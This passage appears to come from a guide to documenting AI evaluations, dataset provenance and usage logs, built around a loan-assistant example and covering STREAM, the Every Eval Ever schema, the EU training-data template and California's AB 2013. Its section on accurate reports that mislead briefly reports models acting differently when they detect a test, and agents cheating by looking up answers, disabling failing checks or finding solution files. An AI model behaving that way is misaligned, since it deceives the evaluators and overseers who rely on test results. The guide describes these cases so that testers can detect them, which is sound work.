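The confidence interval covers only uncertainty from chance, not errors in the answer key, later changes to the assistant, or test cases that differ from the applications the bank receives. For example, only 25 of the 500 test applicants might be self-employed. If the assistant decided 15 of these correctly, its accuracy for them would be 60%, with a Wilson interval from 41% to 77%. The overall interval of 85% to 91% would mislead a self-employed applicant. Adding thousands of salaried applicants to the test would narrow the overall interval without making it more relevant to self-employed applicants.

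### Baselines and the conclusion

The assistant's score of 88% is only 8 points higher than a program would get by approving everyone, because 400 of the 500 test applicants qualified for a loan. The two kinds of error also matter separately. Suppose the assistant wrongly refused 45 of the 400 who qualified and wrongly approved 15 of the 100 who did not. It then refused 130 people in all, 45 of them (35%) wrongly. The 35% matters far more to a refused applicant than the 88%. It would change if the share of qualified applicants at the bank differed from the share in the test, so the report should give all the counts.

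Human scores are often the most useful comparison. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its scores were worrying. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts. The model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, the experts took the virology test in a harder format than the model did, so that comparison favours the model. STREAM includes a criterion that the report describe how the human test differed from the AI test.

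Even a fair comparison of scores does not show how much an AI system would help a person. Uplift studies measure this directly by comparing how well people do a task with the system and with ordinary tools such as internet search. They fall outside STREAM's first version. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a separate draft guide to them for comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the agency's new term.)

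The author should conclude no more than the test supports. The loan tester concludes that the assistant is fit to help staff but not to refuse applicants by itself, because so many of its refusals were wrong. Under STREAM, the author also names a result that would have overturned the conclusion. The tester could write, "We would have rejected the assistant for any use if the lower end of the interval had been 80% or less, because approving everyone scores 80%." This bar is quite low and readers may well object to it, which they can do only if the tester states it.

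The author should also state whether the tester set this condition before seeing the results, for the same reason that researchers register drug trials. The network recommends preregistration, in which testers write, review and approve their plan, including a draft of the report, before they start working with the model.

To meet three more of STREAM's criteria, the author reports any notable disagreement about what the results mean, predicts how models might perform in the near future, and states how long the company had to interpret the results before release. The time available matters because results that arrived the evening before a launch probably had little influence on the decision to go ahead.

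### Accurate reports that mislead

Selective publication can mislead readers of AI tests as it did with the antidepressant trials. Suppose a company has ten versions of an assistant, each with a true accuracy of 88%, and tests each on a new sample of 500 applications. By chance alone, the best of the ten will score about 90% on average. If the company publishes only that score, readers will think the assistant is more accurate than it is, even though the result is real. McCaslin and colleagues cite cases from tests of general abilities in which companies tried several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, or compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. They warn that similar practices could spread to safety tests. The number of tests given in the report should therefore include those of every version the company tried.

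Some models behave differently when something in the input suggests that they are being tested. In the loan case, an applicant called "Test Person 17" would be an obvious clue, which is one reason to use real applications and change the names to ordinary ones. The network asks testers to report any case in which a model mentions that it may be in a test, and to discuss how this could affect the result. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that it did not. There is no reliable way to measure this unmentioned recognition yet.

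A model can also get the right answer without doing the task. CAISI, the US centre that publishes the report template, and other evaluators have found that AI agents can use their tools to cheat in tests. The network's examples include agents that looked up benchmark answers online, disabled the checks they were failing, or found files with the solutions. In the loan test, the assistant could score well without understanding the payslips if file names such as "application-0412-approved.pdf" revealed the banks' original decisions.

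The total score would not reveal this, but a transcript of the assistant's work might. Testers should therefore read a sample of transcripts, especially those with failures or strange results, and describe what they found. They should also keep the complete inputs and outputs with the settings and the version of the test code. NIST's AI 800-2 draft describes the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton University researchers want NIST to treat their release as a precondition for judging an agent's safety. They read transcripts from a customer-service test and found incorrect charges and refunds that the final scores had not shown.

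A tester could meet all 28 criteria and still have run a poor test. For example, the loan tester could have saved money by using the banks' original decisions as the answer key instead of hiring underwriters. The report could describe this choice fully, along with the exact version, the interval and the baseline. But a high score would show only that the assistant decides as the banks did, including any unfair refusals.

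## Storing evaluation results in a common format

A written report lets a reader judge one test, but a bank comparing ten loan assistants or a researcher tracking hundreds of models has to combine the results of many tests. Copying the scores into one table is not enough, because two scores with the same label may measure different things.

### Same label, different scores

Testers have reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the language model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering dozens of subjects. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to the evaluation harness, the software that feeds questions to a model and scores its answers. The higher score came from HELM and the lower one from lm-eval-harness. Harnesses can differ, for example, in how they identify the model's answer. One might read the letter the model writes, while another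 picks the option the model gives the highest probability.

Even the name of a measure can be ambiguous. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. The calculation starts with the total loss L, which adds up the model's prediction errors over the whole text. Some testers divide L by the number of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), and others divide it by the number of words:

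token perplexity = e^(L / number of tokens)

word perplexity = e^(L / number of words)

For the model Llama-2-7B on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the first formula gives a perplexity of 5.47 per token and the second gives 8.79 per word, although L is the same. The choice of formula also affects comparisons between models. OPT-6.7B scores 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word, so its perplexity is about twice Llama's on the first measure and 1.4 times on the second.

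### The Every Eval Ever schema

Every Eval Ever is a schema for test results, with a public database of records that follow it. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities, companies and non-profits, launched it in February 2026. By May the database held more than 200,000 results, which contributors had converted from 31 formats. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the tests would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending on the price of the model, though they consider the low end unrealistic. Each record describes one run of a test and has five blocks of fields.

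The source block identifies the organisation behind the result and its relationship to the model's developer. It also shows whether the contributor ran the test or copied the score from a paper or a leaderboard (a public ranking of models).

The model block records the model's name and whether the tester used it through a company's online service or ran it on their own machines.

The settings block covers choices such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer.

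The results block contains the score and how to interpret it, including its range, its uncertainty and whether lower is better. A score of 0.31 is good if it measures how toxic a model's answers are, but poor if it is the share of programming tasks the model solved.

The item-level block is an optional separate file with one line per question. Each line has the question, the correct answer, the model's output and its score. For an agent, the line can also list every tool the agent used.

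A short record for the loan test could look like this, with real field names and invented entries:

```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "loan-test/provider_assistant-2.3/1789430400",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1789430400",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "Outside tester",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party",
    "additional_details": {"paid_by": "provider"}
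  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "tester-harness", "version": "1.4"},
  "model_info": {
    "name": "Loan assistant 2.3",
    "id": "provider/assistant-2.3",
    "additional_details": {"payslip_reader": "version 5"}
  },
  "evaluation_results": [
    {
      "evaluation_name": "Correct loan decisions",
      "source_data": {"dataset_name": "500 past applications",
                      "source_type": "other"},
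      "metric_config": {"lower_is_better": false,
                        "min_score": 0, "max_score": 1},
      "score_details": {"score": 0.88, "uncertainty":
        {"confidence_interval": {"lower": 0.85, "upper": 0.91}}}
    },
    {
      "evaluation_name": "Share of refusals that were wrong",
      "source_data": {"dataset_name": "500 past applications",
                      "source_type": "other"},
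      "metric_config": {"lower_is_better": true,
                        "min_score": 0, "max_score": 1},
      "score_details": {"score": 0.35}
    }
  ],
  "detailed_evaluation_results": {
    "format": "jsonl",
    "file_path": "loan-test_samples.jsonl",
    "total_rows": 500
  }
}
```

The record has no temperature because the provider sets it inside the assistant and did not tell the tester. The schema accepts the record without it. The schema also has no field for who paid for the test, so the tester added that under "additional_details", a free-form field. The tester put the payslip reader's version there too, because the schema describes a model and the assistant is a larger system. These entries will be hard to compare automatically across records, since every tester may word them differently.

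The item-level file is the most useful part for a sceptical reader. A bank could use it to compare versions 2.2 and 2.3 on each application, or to calculate the accuracy for self-employed applicants if the tester had labelled those applicants. But every line must include the question, which here is somebody's loan application, so the tester would have to redact the file or share it privately.

### Incomplete, conflicting and corrected records

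Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records because a strict standard would exclude many existing results. As a result, their database has large gaps. About 98% of its rows omit the hosting service or mark it as unknown. Some of these gaps are legitimate, since a tester who runs a model locally fills in a different field. The 98% figure also depends heavily on alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, which supplied 71% of the results. If each of the 31 formats counts equally, an average of 27% of rows include the service and 23% include the temperature.

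The schema leaves unknown settings blank so that nobody mistakes a default value for a real one. But if an lm-eval-harness log has no numeric score for a question, the converter enters zero and marks the answer as wrong. A reader of the item-level file could then mistake a gap in the log for a failure by the model.

Each run gets its own random identifier, even if another record looks the same. A run's settings can't serve as its identifier because no fixed list of settings describes a test completely. Both LLaMA scores are therefore valid records, and the name of the harness shows why they differ. However, anyone who averages the records may count the same run twice. The validation software warns about likely duplicates but does not reject them.

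Contributors correct a record by adding a new one. The old record stays in the database with a link to its replacement, and a retracted record stays with a short reason. This lets researchers repeat an earlier analysis on the data it used and lets readers see what changed, but people calculating new results need to filter out the old records. These rules were still a proposal when Batzner and colleagues described them, because nobody had yet disputed a record. If a developer complained that a leaderboard used an outdated harness, for example, the maintainers would mark the record as disputed and invite the developer to submit a new run, but they would not decide which of two valid runs is right.

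### Repeating old tests

Batzner and colleagues tested whether the format helps people check old results by rerunning three small models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on 14 benchmarks that already had published item-level results from HELM. They converted both sets of results to the common format, matched the questions by content and counted how often the old and new scores were equal.

The matching worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The other three involved Entity-Matching, a test of whether two product listings describe the same item. The old and new runs each had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers, but not one question was the same. A newer version of a data-processing library had ordered the rows differently, so the same random selection picked different questions. Matching the results by ID number would have compared answers to unrelated questions.

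On a test of logical reasoning, Pythia's answers in the old run were all blank and scored zero, while some of its answers in the new run were correct. The researchers could see the blanks in the common format, but they found the cause only in HELM's own files. Each answer had begun with a line break, which HELM treated as the end of the answer. The old run had apparently used an outside hosting service, and the new one used different software.

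On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed for each model. The settings explain why agreement was not complete. The temperature was 1.0, so a model could answer the same question differently each time. If a model has a probability p of getting a question right, two independent runs agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

For example, if p = 0.04, then p² + (1 − p)² is 0.0016 + 0.9216, or about 92%. The two runs also differed slightly because the old files stored one answer per question and the new ones stored five.

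Some smaller differences, mostly in Pythia's answers, remain unexplained. The agreement figures are also inflated, because two different wrong answers count as agreement if both score zero. All the tests used single questions and old, small models, so they provide little evidence of how well anyone could repeat a test of a current agent.

### An audit of published results

In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues used the Every Eval Ever database to audit how organisations report test results. By June 2026 their collection had 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

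Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric (the measure used for the score), 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For most tests, the software checked only for the temperature and the maximum answer length. For agents, it also checked for the harness, the test plan and the limits on the run, and every agent result lacked both the test plan and the limits. On the 180 pairs of model and benchmark reported by both developers and outsiders, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

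The 96.5% could overstate the share of tests that nobody can repeat, because a setting stated in a paper's appendix counts as missing if the contributor did not copy it. It could also be too low, since a tester would need much more than a temperature and an answer length to repeat most tests, and the audit did not check for details such as the random seed or the hardware.

The audit also found that the median benchmark's documentation was only 10.7% complete, or 3 of the 28 fields that the software checked. Most of the fields describe the benchmark itself, such as its goals and limitations, and come from automatically generated "benchmark cards". Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, documentation was 93% complete for those with a card and 11% complete for those without one. The low median therefore mainly reflects the shortage of cards, and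 a benchmark with an excellent paper but no card would still score badly.

### Two figures for disagreement

Of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had scores from only one party, leaving about 900 with scores from several. Ghosh and colleagues flagged a disagreement if the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range. They found disagreements in 7.2% of these pairs, but in 51.9% of the cases where several organisations had reported scores on the same metric.

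The figures differ because they have different denominators. The first is a share of all the roughly 900 pairs, about 65 of which had a disagreement. The second, 51.9%, is a share of the 181 groups of scores that have the same model, benchmark and metric, 94 of which had a disagreement. Those groups cover at most 181 pairs, so at least 700 or so pairs had no such group, and the first figure counts them as agreements. The second figure is the better guide to how often comparable scores conflict, but it is based on few cases, and one pair can contribute several groups.

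Some of the 94 disagreements may be errors in matching names. In samples that the researchers checked by hand, their software identified 98.3% of models correctly, but only 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. Treating two benchmarks as one can create a false disagreement, and splitting one benchmark into two can hide a real one. In one of the paper's examples, Hugging Face reports a score of 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reports 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones.

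The 5% threshold is arbitrary and does not account for chance. Suppose the loan assistant's true accuracy is 88%, and two testers each try it on a separate random sample of 100 applications. Their scores will differ by more than 5 points nearly a quarter of the time. With 10,000 applications each, a gap of 3 points would almost certainly be real, but the software would not flag it. A better rule would use the uncertainty of each score. The schema has a field for this, but many contributors leave it blank.

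### What the database leaves out

The database contains only published or contributed results, so it cannot correct for tests that companies kept private. English-language benchmarks and the largest models are overrepresented. Five companies made 23 of the 24 systems with the most results, according to Batzner and colleagues.

Agent results are a particular weakness because they depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% with the scaffold Claude Code and 42% with CORE-Agent. But the older Opus 4.1 scored 42% with Claude Code and 51% with CORE-Agent. A record that names only the model would therefore be misleading. The schema can record the scaffold, the tools and the cost, but contributors have to supply them.

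Systems that combine several models fit even less well. If the loan assistant used one model to read payslips and another to write the assessment, the tester would have to choose one as "the model" and describe the other in the free-text details.

### Changes and adoption since June 2026

The schema was still at version 0.2.2 in July 2026. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* from that month contains 79 open comments on it and no resolved ones. The maintainers plan to support systems with several models later, when they divide the schema into modules. One commenter pointed out that no field distinguishes an average over many benchmarks from a score on one, so software cannot reliably tell which one a result is.

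A more serious problem is that contributors disagree about what "third party" means. The website LLM Stats, for example, collects scores from many sources, including developers. If it copies a developer's score, the result should count as first-party, because the developer ran the test. A proposed fix would apply that rule but was still open in July. Adopting it could change some of the audit's counts of who reported what.

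Contributors can also send their results to Hugging Face. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a converter that puts a score on the model's page with a link to the full record. The converter covers only four benchmarks so far, and before posting it checks whether the page already has a different score for the same test. Developers can hide results on their own models' pages, although the full record stays in the database. Organisations that submit through their own accounts get a checkmark on the coalition's site, which confirms where the results came from but not that anyone has repeated the test.

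There are few signs that others use Every Eval Ever. A testing module for Drupal, a system for building websites, can now import its records. In IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, Jan Batzner, who co-leads the project, predicts that reporting will change once the community sets a standard. The half-empty model cards on Hugging Face are a reason to doubt this, but Every Eval Ever takes less work to fill in, because its converters copy the settings from the logs of three common harnesses. Most of the database, however, consists of scores copied from papers, and the converters can't recover settings that the papers left out.

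## Recording where data came from

Even a complete record of a test's settings does not cover the model's training data, which may include the test questions. People whose documents are in the data also have reasons to ask where it came from. Those who collect and change the data need to record what it contains and where it came from as they work, because many of these facts soon become impossible to recover.

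### Writing the record as the data arrives

Suppose the provider adapted its assistant with 40,000 past loan applications from three banks, and one of them, Bank B, supplied 12,000. For Bank B's batch, the provider's staff would record:

1. The source: Bank B's lending department, with the name of the file it sent and the file's hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the file changes.
2. How and when they obtained it: by secure transfer on 3 February 2026. The applications themselves date from 2021 to 2024, which is a separate fact.
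3. The licence or legal basis: a contract that allows use in credit software until the end of 2028, and Bank B's statement of why it may share its customers' personal data.
4. Each change: on 10 February, version 1.7 of a script replaced names with codes and turned scanned documents into text.
5. What they removed: 700 applications whose income documents the script could not read, which left 11,300.
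6. Which versions used it: training set 4, and versions 2.2 and 2.3 of the assistant.

Removals are easy to leave out of the record, but they can explain a later failure. If most of the 700 removed applicants were self-employed people with handwritten accounts, their absence may be one reason the assistant does badly on the self-employed.

The legal entry is often the hardest to fill in, because a dataset with one owner can contain material that belongs to thousands of others. The European Commission points out in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) that a dataset anyone can download for free may still contain licensed material.

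### The loan assistant's data as a graph

PROV, the W3C's provenance standard, turns such a list into a graph with three kinds of node. An entity is a thing in a fixed state, such as a file. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as cleaning a file. An agent is a person, organisation or program responsible for an activity or an entity. A changed file counts as a new entity, so the graph keeps both the old and new states.

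Part of the assistant's history would look like this in PROV's text notation, slightly shortened:

```
wasAttributedTo(bankB-raw, bankB)
used(cleaning, bankB-raw)
wasAssociatedWith(cleaning, provider-data-team)
wasGeneratedBy(bankB-clean, cleaning)
wasDerivedFrom(bankB-clean, bankB-raw)
wasDerivedFrom(synthetic-payslips, bankB-clean)
wasDerivedFrom(training-set-4, bankB-clean)
wasDerivedFrom(training-set-4, synthetic-payslips)
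wasDerivedFrom(assistant-2.3, training-set-4)
wasDerivedFrom(assistant-2.3, language-model-7)
```

A reader can follow the derivations back from the assistant to find its sources, or forward from Bank B's file to find everything that file affected. Extra attributes record the licence, the dates and the reasons for each change. The derivations can't be traced back past "language-model-7", because only the model's developer knows what went into it.

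### Withdrawing a source

Suppose that in October 2026 Bank B discovers it had no right to share applications that came through brokers, and withdraws the whole batch. The provider follows the graph forward from the raw file to the cleaned copy, training set 4 and two versions of the assistant. The provider also finds the synthetic payslips, which a program modelled on Bank B's payslips. Without the graph, staff could easily have missed these because they contain no real customer's details.

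The provider then deletes the files and marks them as invalidated, with the date, but keeps the entries that describe them. Deleting a file does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. The surest remedy is to retrain the assistant without the batch, test it and release it as a new version. Methods for making a model "unlearn" data are cheaper, but it is hard to check whether they worked. The provider also can't tell from the graph whether Bank B's data changed the decision on any one applicant.

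This has happened with much larger datasets. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion images, included links to over 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION, its publisher, withdrew the list and released a new version in August 2024 with 2,236 suspect links removed. LAION could remove them fairly precisely because the dataset was a list of links, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded or change models already trained on them.

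### Checking whether the model saw the test

Researchers call it contamination when test questions end up in a model's training data. Suppose 60 of the 500 test applications were also in training set 4, and the assistant got all 60 right. It got 380 of the other 440 right, so its accuracy on new applications was 86%, rather than the 88% it scored on all 500. The tester can find the 60 in minutes if the provider and the three banks have kept the same application numbers throughout. Without those numbers, matching the applications is much harder because names were replaced and documents reformatted.

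Developers of large language models face the same problem with far more text. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI said it had tried to remove benchmark questions from the training data, but a bug left some in. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so the company searched for overlaps and compared the scores on clean and suspect questions. Such searches look for matching strings of words and can miss reworded questions. Yang and colleagues showed this in 2023 by training a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, on reworded benchmark questions. It scored about as well as GPT-4, and the usual overlap searches did not detect the reworded questions.

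Outsiders who cannot see the training data can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind. In 2024, researchers at the company Scale AI wrote over 1,000 school mathematics problems to match GSM8K, a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading models of the time did about as well on them as on GSM8K. A drop suggests contamination but does not prove it, because the new problems may be slightly harder.

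Dates offer a simpler way to check whether test questions were in the training data. Under the EU template, a developer states the month it last collected training data. Questions that nobody had published or shared by then cannot have been in the data, provided the developer has not trained the model further since. The test's provenance record therefore needs the date when anyone first published or shared its questions.

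In comments on NIST's earlier outline for documenting datasets and models, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-society group, asked for developers to directly disclose any overlap between training and evaluation data, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The July 2026 draft, by Amironesei and Dunietz, lets a model's documentation refer to a separate record for each training and evaluation dataset, so a reader could compare the two lists. But the draft has no field specifically for overlap, and comparing dataset names would not reveal a benchmark question that someone had copied onto a web page.

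### Why nobody can rebuild the record later

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, tried to rebuild missing records. In an audit first published in 2023, its lawyers and machine-learning specialists traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their papers, code and original sources. They then compared the licences they found with those listed on hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub. The sites listed no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did list were wrong, often because the true licence was stricter.

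This research greatly reduced the share of datasets without a known licence, to about 30%, but that still left hundreds. These were public datasets described in papers. An in-house dataset whose creators have changed jobs would presumably be harder to trace.

A later study by the group, covering nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets, found that fewer than a third had restrictive licences. Yet over 80% of the content in the widely used datasets came from sources that barred commercial use. A developer who recorded only the dataset's own licence would have missed most of the restrictions.

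Permissions for scraped data also change. For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the same group examined the crawling rules and terms of use of 14,000 websites that supply common training datasets. In about a year, sites fully closed off roughly 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, to AI crawlers. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was 28%. A page open to crawlers in spring 2023 could be closed a year later, so a developer that did not save the rules when it scraped the page has trouble proving that it followed them. The page itself may also have changed or vanished.

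It is hard to tell from a finished model what data it was trained on. Researchers can test statistically whether a given text was in the training data, but in 2024 Duan and colleagues found that such tests were barely better than guessing for most of the language models and texts they tried.

Synthetic data is difficult in a different way because it has no original document. The record for a made-up payslip, for example, has to describe the program that generated it, along with the instructions and real data behind that program. If one model learns from the output of another, which learned from a third, the full trail passes through several companies. Web pages now contain a lot of unlabelled AI text, so a company that scrapes them may collect synthetic data without knowing it.

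For images, video and sound, content credentials can help to tell recordings from generated files. A credential is a signed note attached to a file, recording which device or program made it and any edits. The format follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Credentials cover the origin of one file, while a dataset's provenance record also covers how the collector obtained the file, on what terms, and which models used it. Many websites strip the note from uploads, so a missing note is weak evidence that a file was generated. A valid note identifies the signer and shows that nobody has altered the file since it was signed. It does not show that the content is true, since a photo of a forged payslip can carry genuine credentials.

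### What each format covers

*Datasheets for Datasets*, published by Timnit Gebru and colleagues in 2018, is the best-known early format. It lists questions for dataset creators about why they made the dataset, what is in it, and how they collected, cleaned and shared it. Creators answer in free text, and the researchers did not want them to automate the answers because they hoped the questions would make people think. Later formats are mostly meant for software, buyers or the public. Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons, describes a dataset's files so that programs can find and load them. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, wrote its standards for businesses that exchange data.

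Two more come from legislation. The EU template is for the public summary that Article 53 of the AI Act requires from every developer of a general-purpose model. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their data on their websites. It has 12 topics but no official form, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

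| Format | Main readers | Detail about sources | Detail about changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets, 2018 | Researchers who use the dataset | Free-text account of who collected the data, how and when | Free-text account of cleaning and labelling |
| Croissant, 2024 | Software | Creator and licence of the dataset; address and hash of each file | Little in the core format, more in an extension |
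| Data & Trust Alliance, 2024 | Companies that buy or share data | Issuer, earlier sources, dates, place of origin, consent, licence | Date of the previous version; privacy tools used |
| NIST draft, 2026 | The public | Sources by name, or by kind if there are too many | Preparation of the data; optional log of later changes |
| EU template, 2025 | The public, especially rights-holders | Large public datasets and the main scraped websites by name; licensed data by type only | Steps to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content |
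| AB 2013, 2024 | The public in California | Sources or owners of the datasets, in summary | Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data |

For the provider's own files, a Croissant record plus the six entries above would be a good start. NIST's default profile, a more detailed version of its basic template, has most of the same fields, including one for the chain of custody, but only a few are compulsory. It requires some entry under "composition and provenance", but only recommends naming the sources and leaves the method of collection and the chain of custody optional. Amironesei and Dunietz allow anyone to write a stricter profile, so a banking regulator or trade body could make those fields compulsory for lending data.

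The EU template has more exact thresholds. The developer names a public dataset if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text or images. At most 33 datasets of each type can exceed 3%, and the developer describes the rest in general terms. For pages it scraped itself, the developer lists the top 10% of website domains by amount of content. A company that scraped two million domains would name 200,000 and leave out the rest, probably including most personal sites. Small companies list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

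For data under a commercial licence, the developer discloses only that it has some and its type, such as text or images. The European Commission reasons that the rights-holders already know, since they signed the agreements. They do, but researchers and downstream companies get almost no information. Developers also report the size of the training data only in broad bands. One of the three bands for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range.

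The refused loan applicant would learn little from such a summary, because it covers the language model's training but not the documents a system reads while in use, and usually not the bank data a software company uses to adapt an assistant. For that information, the bank would need the provider's own record.

### What developers have published in Europe

Developers of new models have had to publish summaries of their training content since 2 August 2025, but the EU could not enforce this duty until a year later. The delay seems to have influenced when developers published. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched exhaustively and found only five summaries as of 12 January 2026. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin that publishes their assessments, had found 39 by early August 2026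 and 80 by early December.

AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades each summary from A+ to F, once for transparency and once for usefulness. Of the 64 summaries graded by December, 7 received an A+ for usefulness and 27 received a D+ or lower. The seven came from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Bria AI, none of which is among the industry's largest developers. All the graded summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic received a D+ for usefulness, while Google's two received a C. The grades reflect the researchers' own view of what makes a summary useful, and developers that rely mainly on open or licensed data can write a useful one more easily. Still, the top grades show that a developer can fill in the template informatively.

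AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports the specific faults behind the low grades. No developer named the websites it crawled, although the template has a field for them. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't give the version. Since the archive grows with each crawl, readers can't tell which pages a model was trained on. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, without saying whether it did. Mistral left out the name of its crawler, so website owners could not use the summary to block it.

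Some summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. *Recommendations* (Blankvoort et al., 2026) advises developers to follow the template as exactly as possible and link to the summary from the model's own pages.

By December, AIAL had also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which it could find none. That number is provisional, and a missing summary is not always a breach, because one summary may cover several versions of a model if its content applies to all of them. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the researchers found none for GPT-5.6 Sol and could not tell whether the first was meant to cover both. Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that in late August the Commission asked more than 30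 AI companies, including some that had not published a summary, how they comply with copyright rules.

Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. If they cannot find some of the information, or finding it would take disproportionate effort, they may leave a gap and explain it. This is sensible because the information can be hard to reconstruct, but it also means that developers with the worst records may disclose the least.

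### How much detail can the public demand?

xAI sued California in December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argues that the law is too vague, forces it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and takes its property by exposing its secrets. It later added that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect.

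California replies that the law requires only a high-level description and that xAI has not identified any secret it would have to reveal. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page on its brief supporting the law, adds that users need accurate information about products that are becoming part of their lives. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from the campaign group CAIDP, points out that xAI is claiming secrecy over personal data and copyrighted works that it got from other people.

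On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. The judge considered the summaries to be probably commercial speech, which states can regulate more freely than political speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. As of 28 November, according to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision and the law remained in force.

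The disclosures so far give xAI's secrecy argument little support because they reveal few details. OpenAI's summary groups its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. An illustrator could not tell from this summary whether a particular drawing was in the data, and a rival would not learn much from it either.

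Rights-holders want itemised lists, and another Californian bill, AB 412, would partly meet this demand by requiring developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. In Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), Joe Mullin objects that the bill "demands information that often does not exist". This is a strong objection to naming the owner of every work, since copyright arises without registration and no complete register exists, but a much weaker one to listing web addresses. A crawler needs the address of each page to download it, so a developer can easily save the address and the date, even for billions of pages.

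For websites outside the top 10%, the European Commission recommends that developers tell rights-holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain and used its content for training. A photographer could then learn about their own site without the developer publishing its whole list of addresses. The arrangement is voluntary, however, and a developer that threw away its list could not answer reliably.

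## Logging what a system does in use

The refused applicant needs a log to find out what happened on one particular morning, because provenance records only cover what went into the loan assistant. A good log lets someone who was not there reconstruct which software ran, what information it had, what it produced, and what people did with the result.

### What a log entry needs

Most of the necessary fields follow from that purpose.

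| Field | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Time, with the time zone | The order of events, and which lending rules applied that day |
| System and model version | Which test reports and provenance records are relevant |
| Input, or a reference to it | Whether the applicant's documents arrived complete |
| Data consulted | What else the assistant relied on, such as a credit report, and how old it was |
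| Tool calls | Which other programs the assistant used and what they returned |
| Output | The exact recommendation that staff received |
| Human review or override | Who took the final decision, and whether they changed anything |
| Errors | What failed, and how the software carried on |

A guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has a longer list of 19 items, including response times and attempts at unauthorised access. The guide is not legally binding, and few systems need everything on the list. Its more useful advice is to go through the measures an organisation takes against each risk and decide which need evidence. If the bank guards against wrongful refusals by having an employee check each one, the log needs an entry for every check.

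In AESIA's example of a system that helps decide promotions, the log includes the employer's final decision and the justification for it. In another example, the log of an insulin delivery system includes the patient's blood glucose before and after each dose, so a reader can see whether the dose worked. A bank can't log the equivalent outcome for people it refuses a loan, since nobody finds out whether they would have repaid it.

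### The entry for the refused loan

A log entry for the refusal could look like this, with invented details:

```json
{
  "trace_id": "c07e51",
  "application": "A-20418",
  "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:01+02:00",
  "system": "Loan assistant 2.3",
  "components": {"language_model": "version 7",
                 "payslip_reader": "version 5"},
  "input": {"file": "A-20418.pdf", "pages": 6, "hash": "9c41..."},
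  "data_consulted": [{"source": "credit report",
                      "dated": "2026-10-01"}],
  "tool_calls": [{"tool": "payslip_reader",
                  "result": "monthly income 1450 euros"}],
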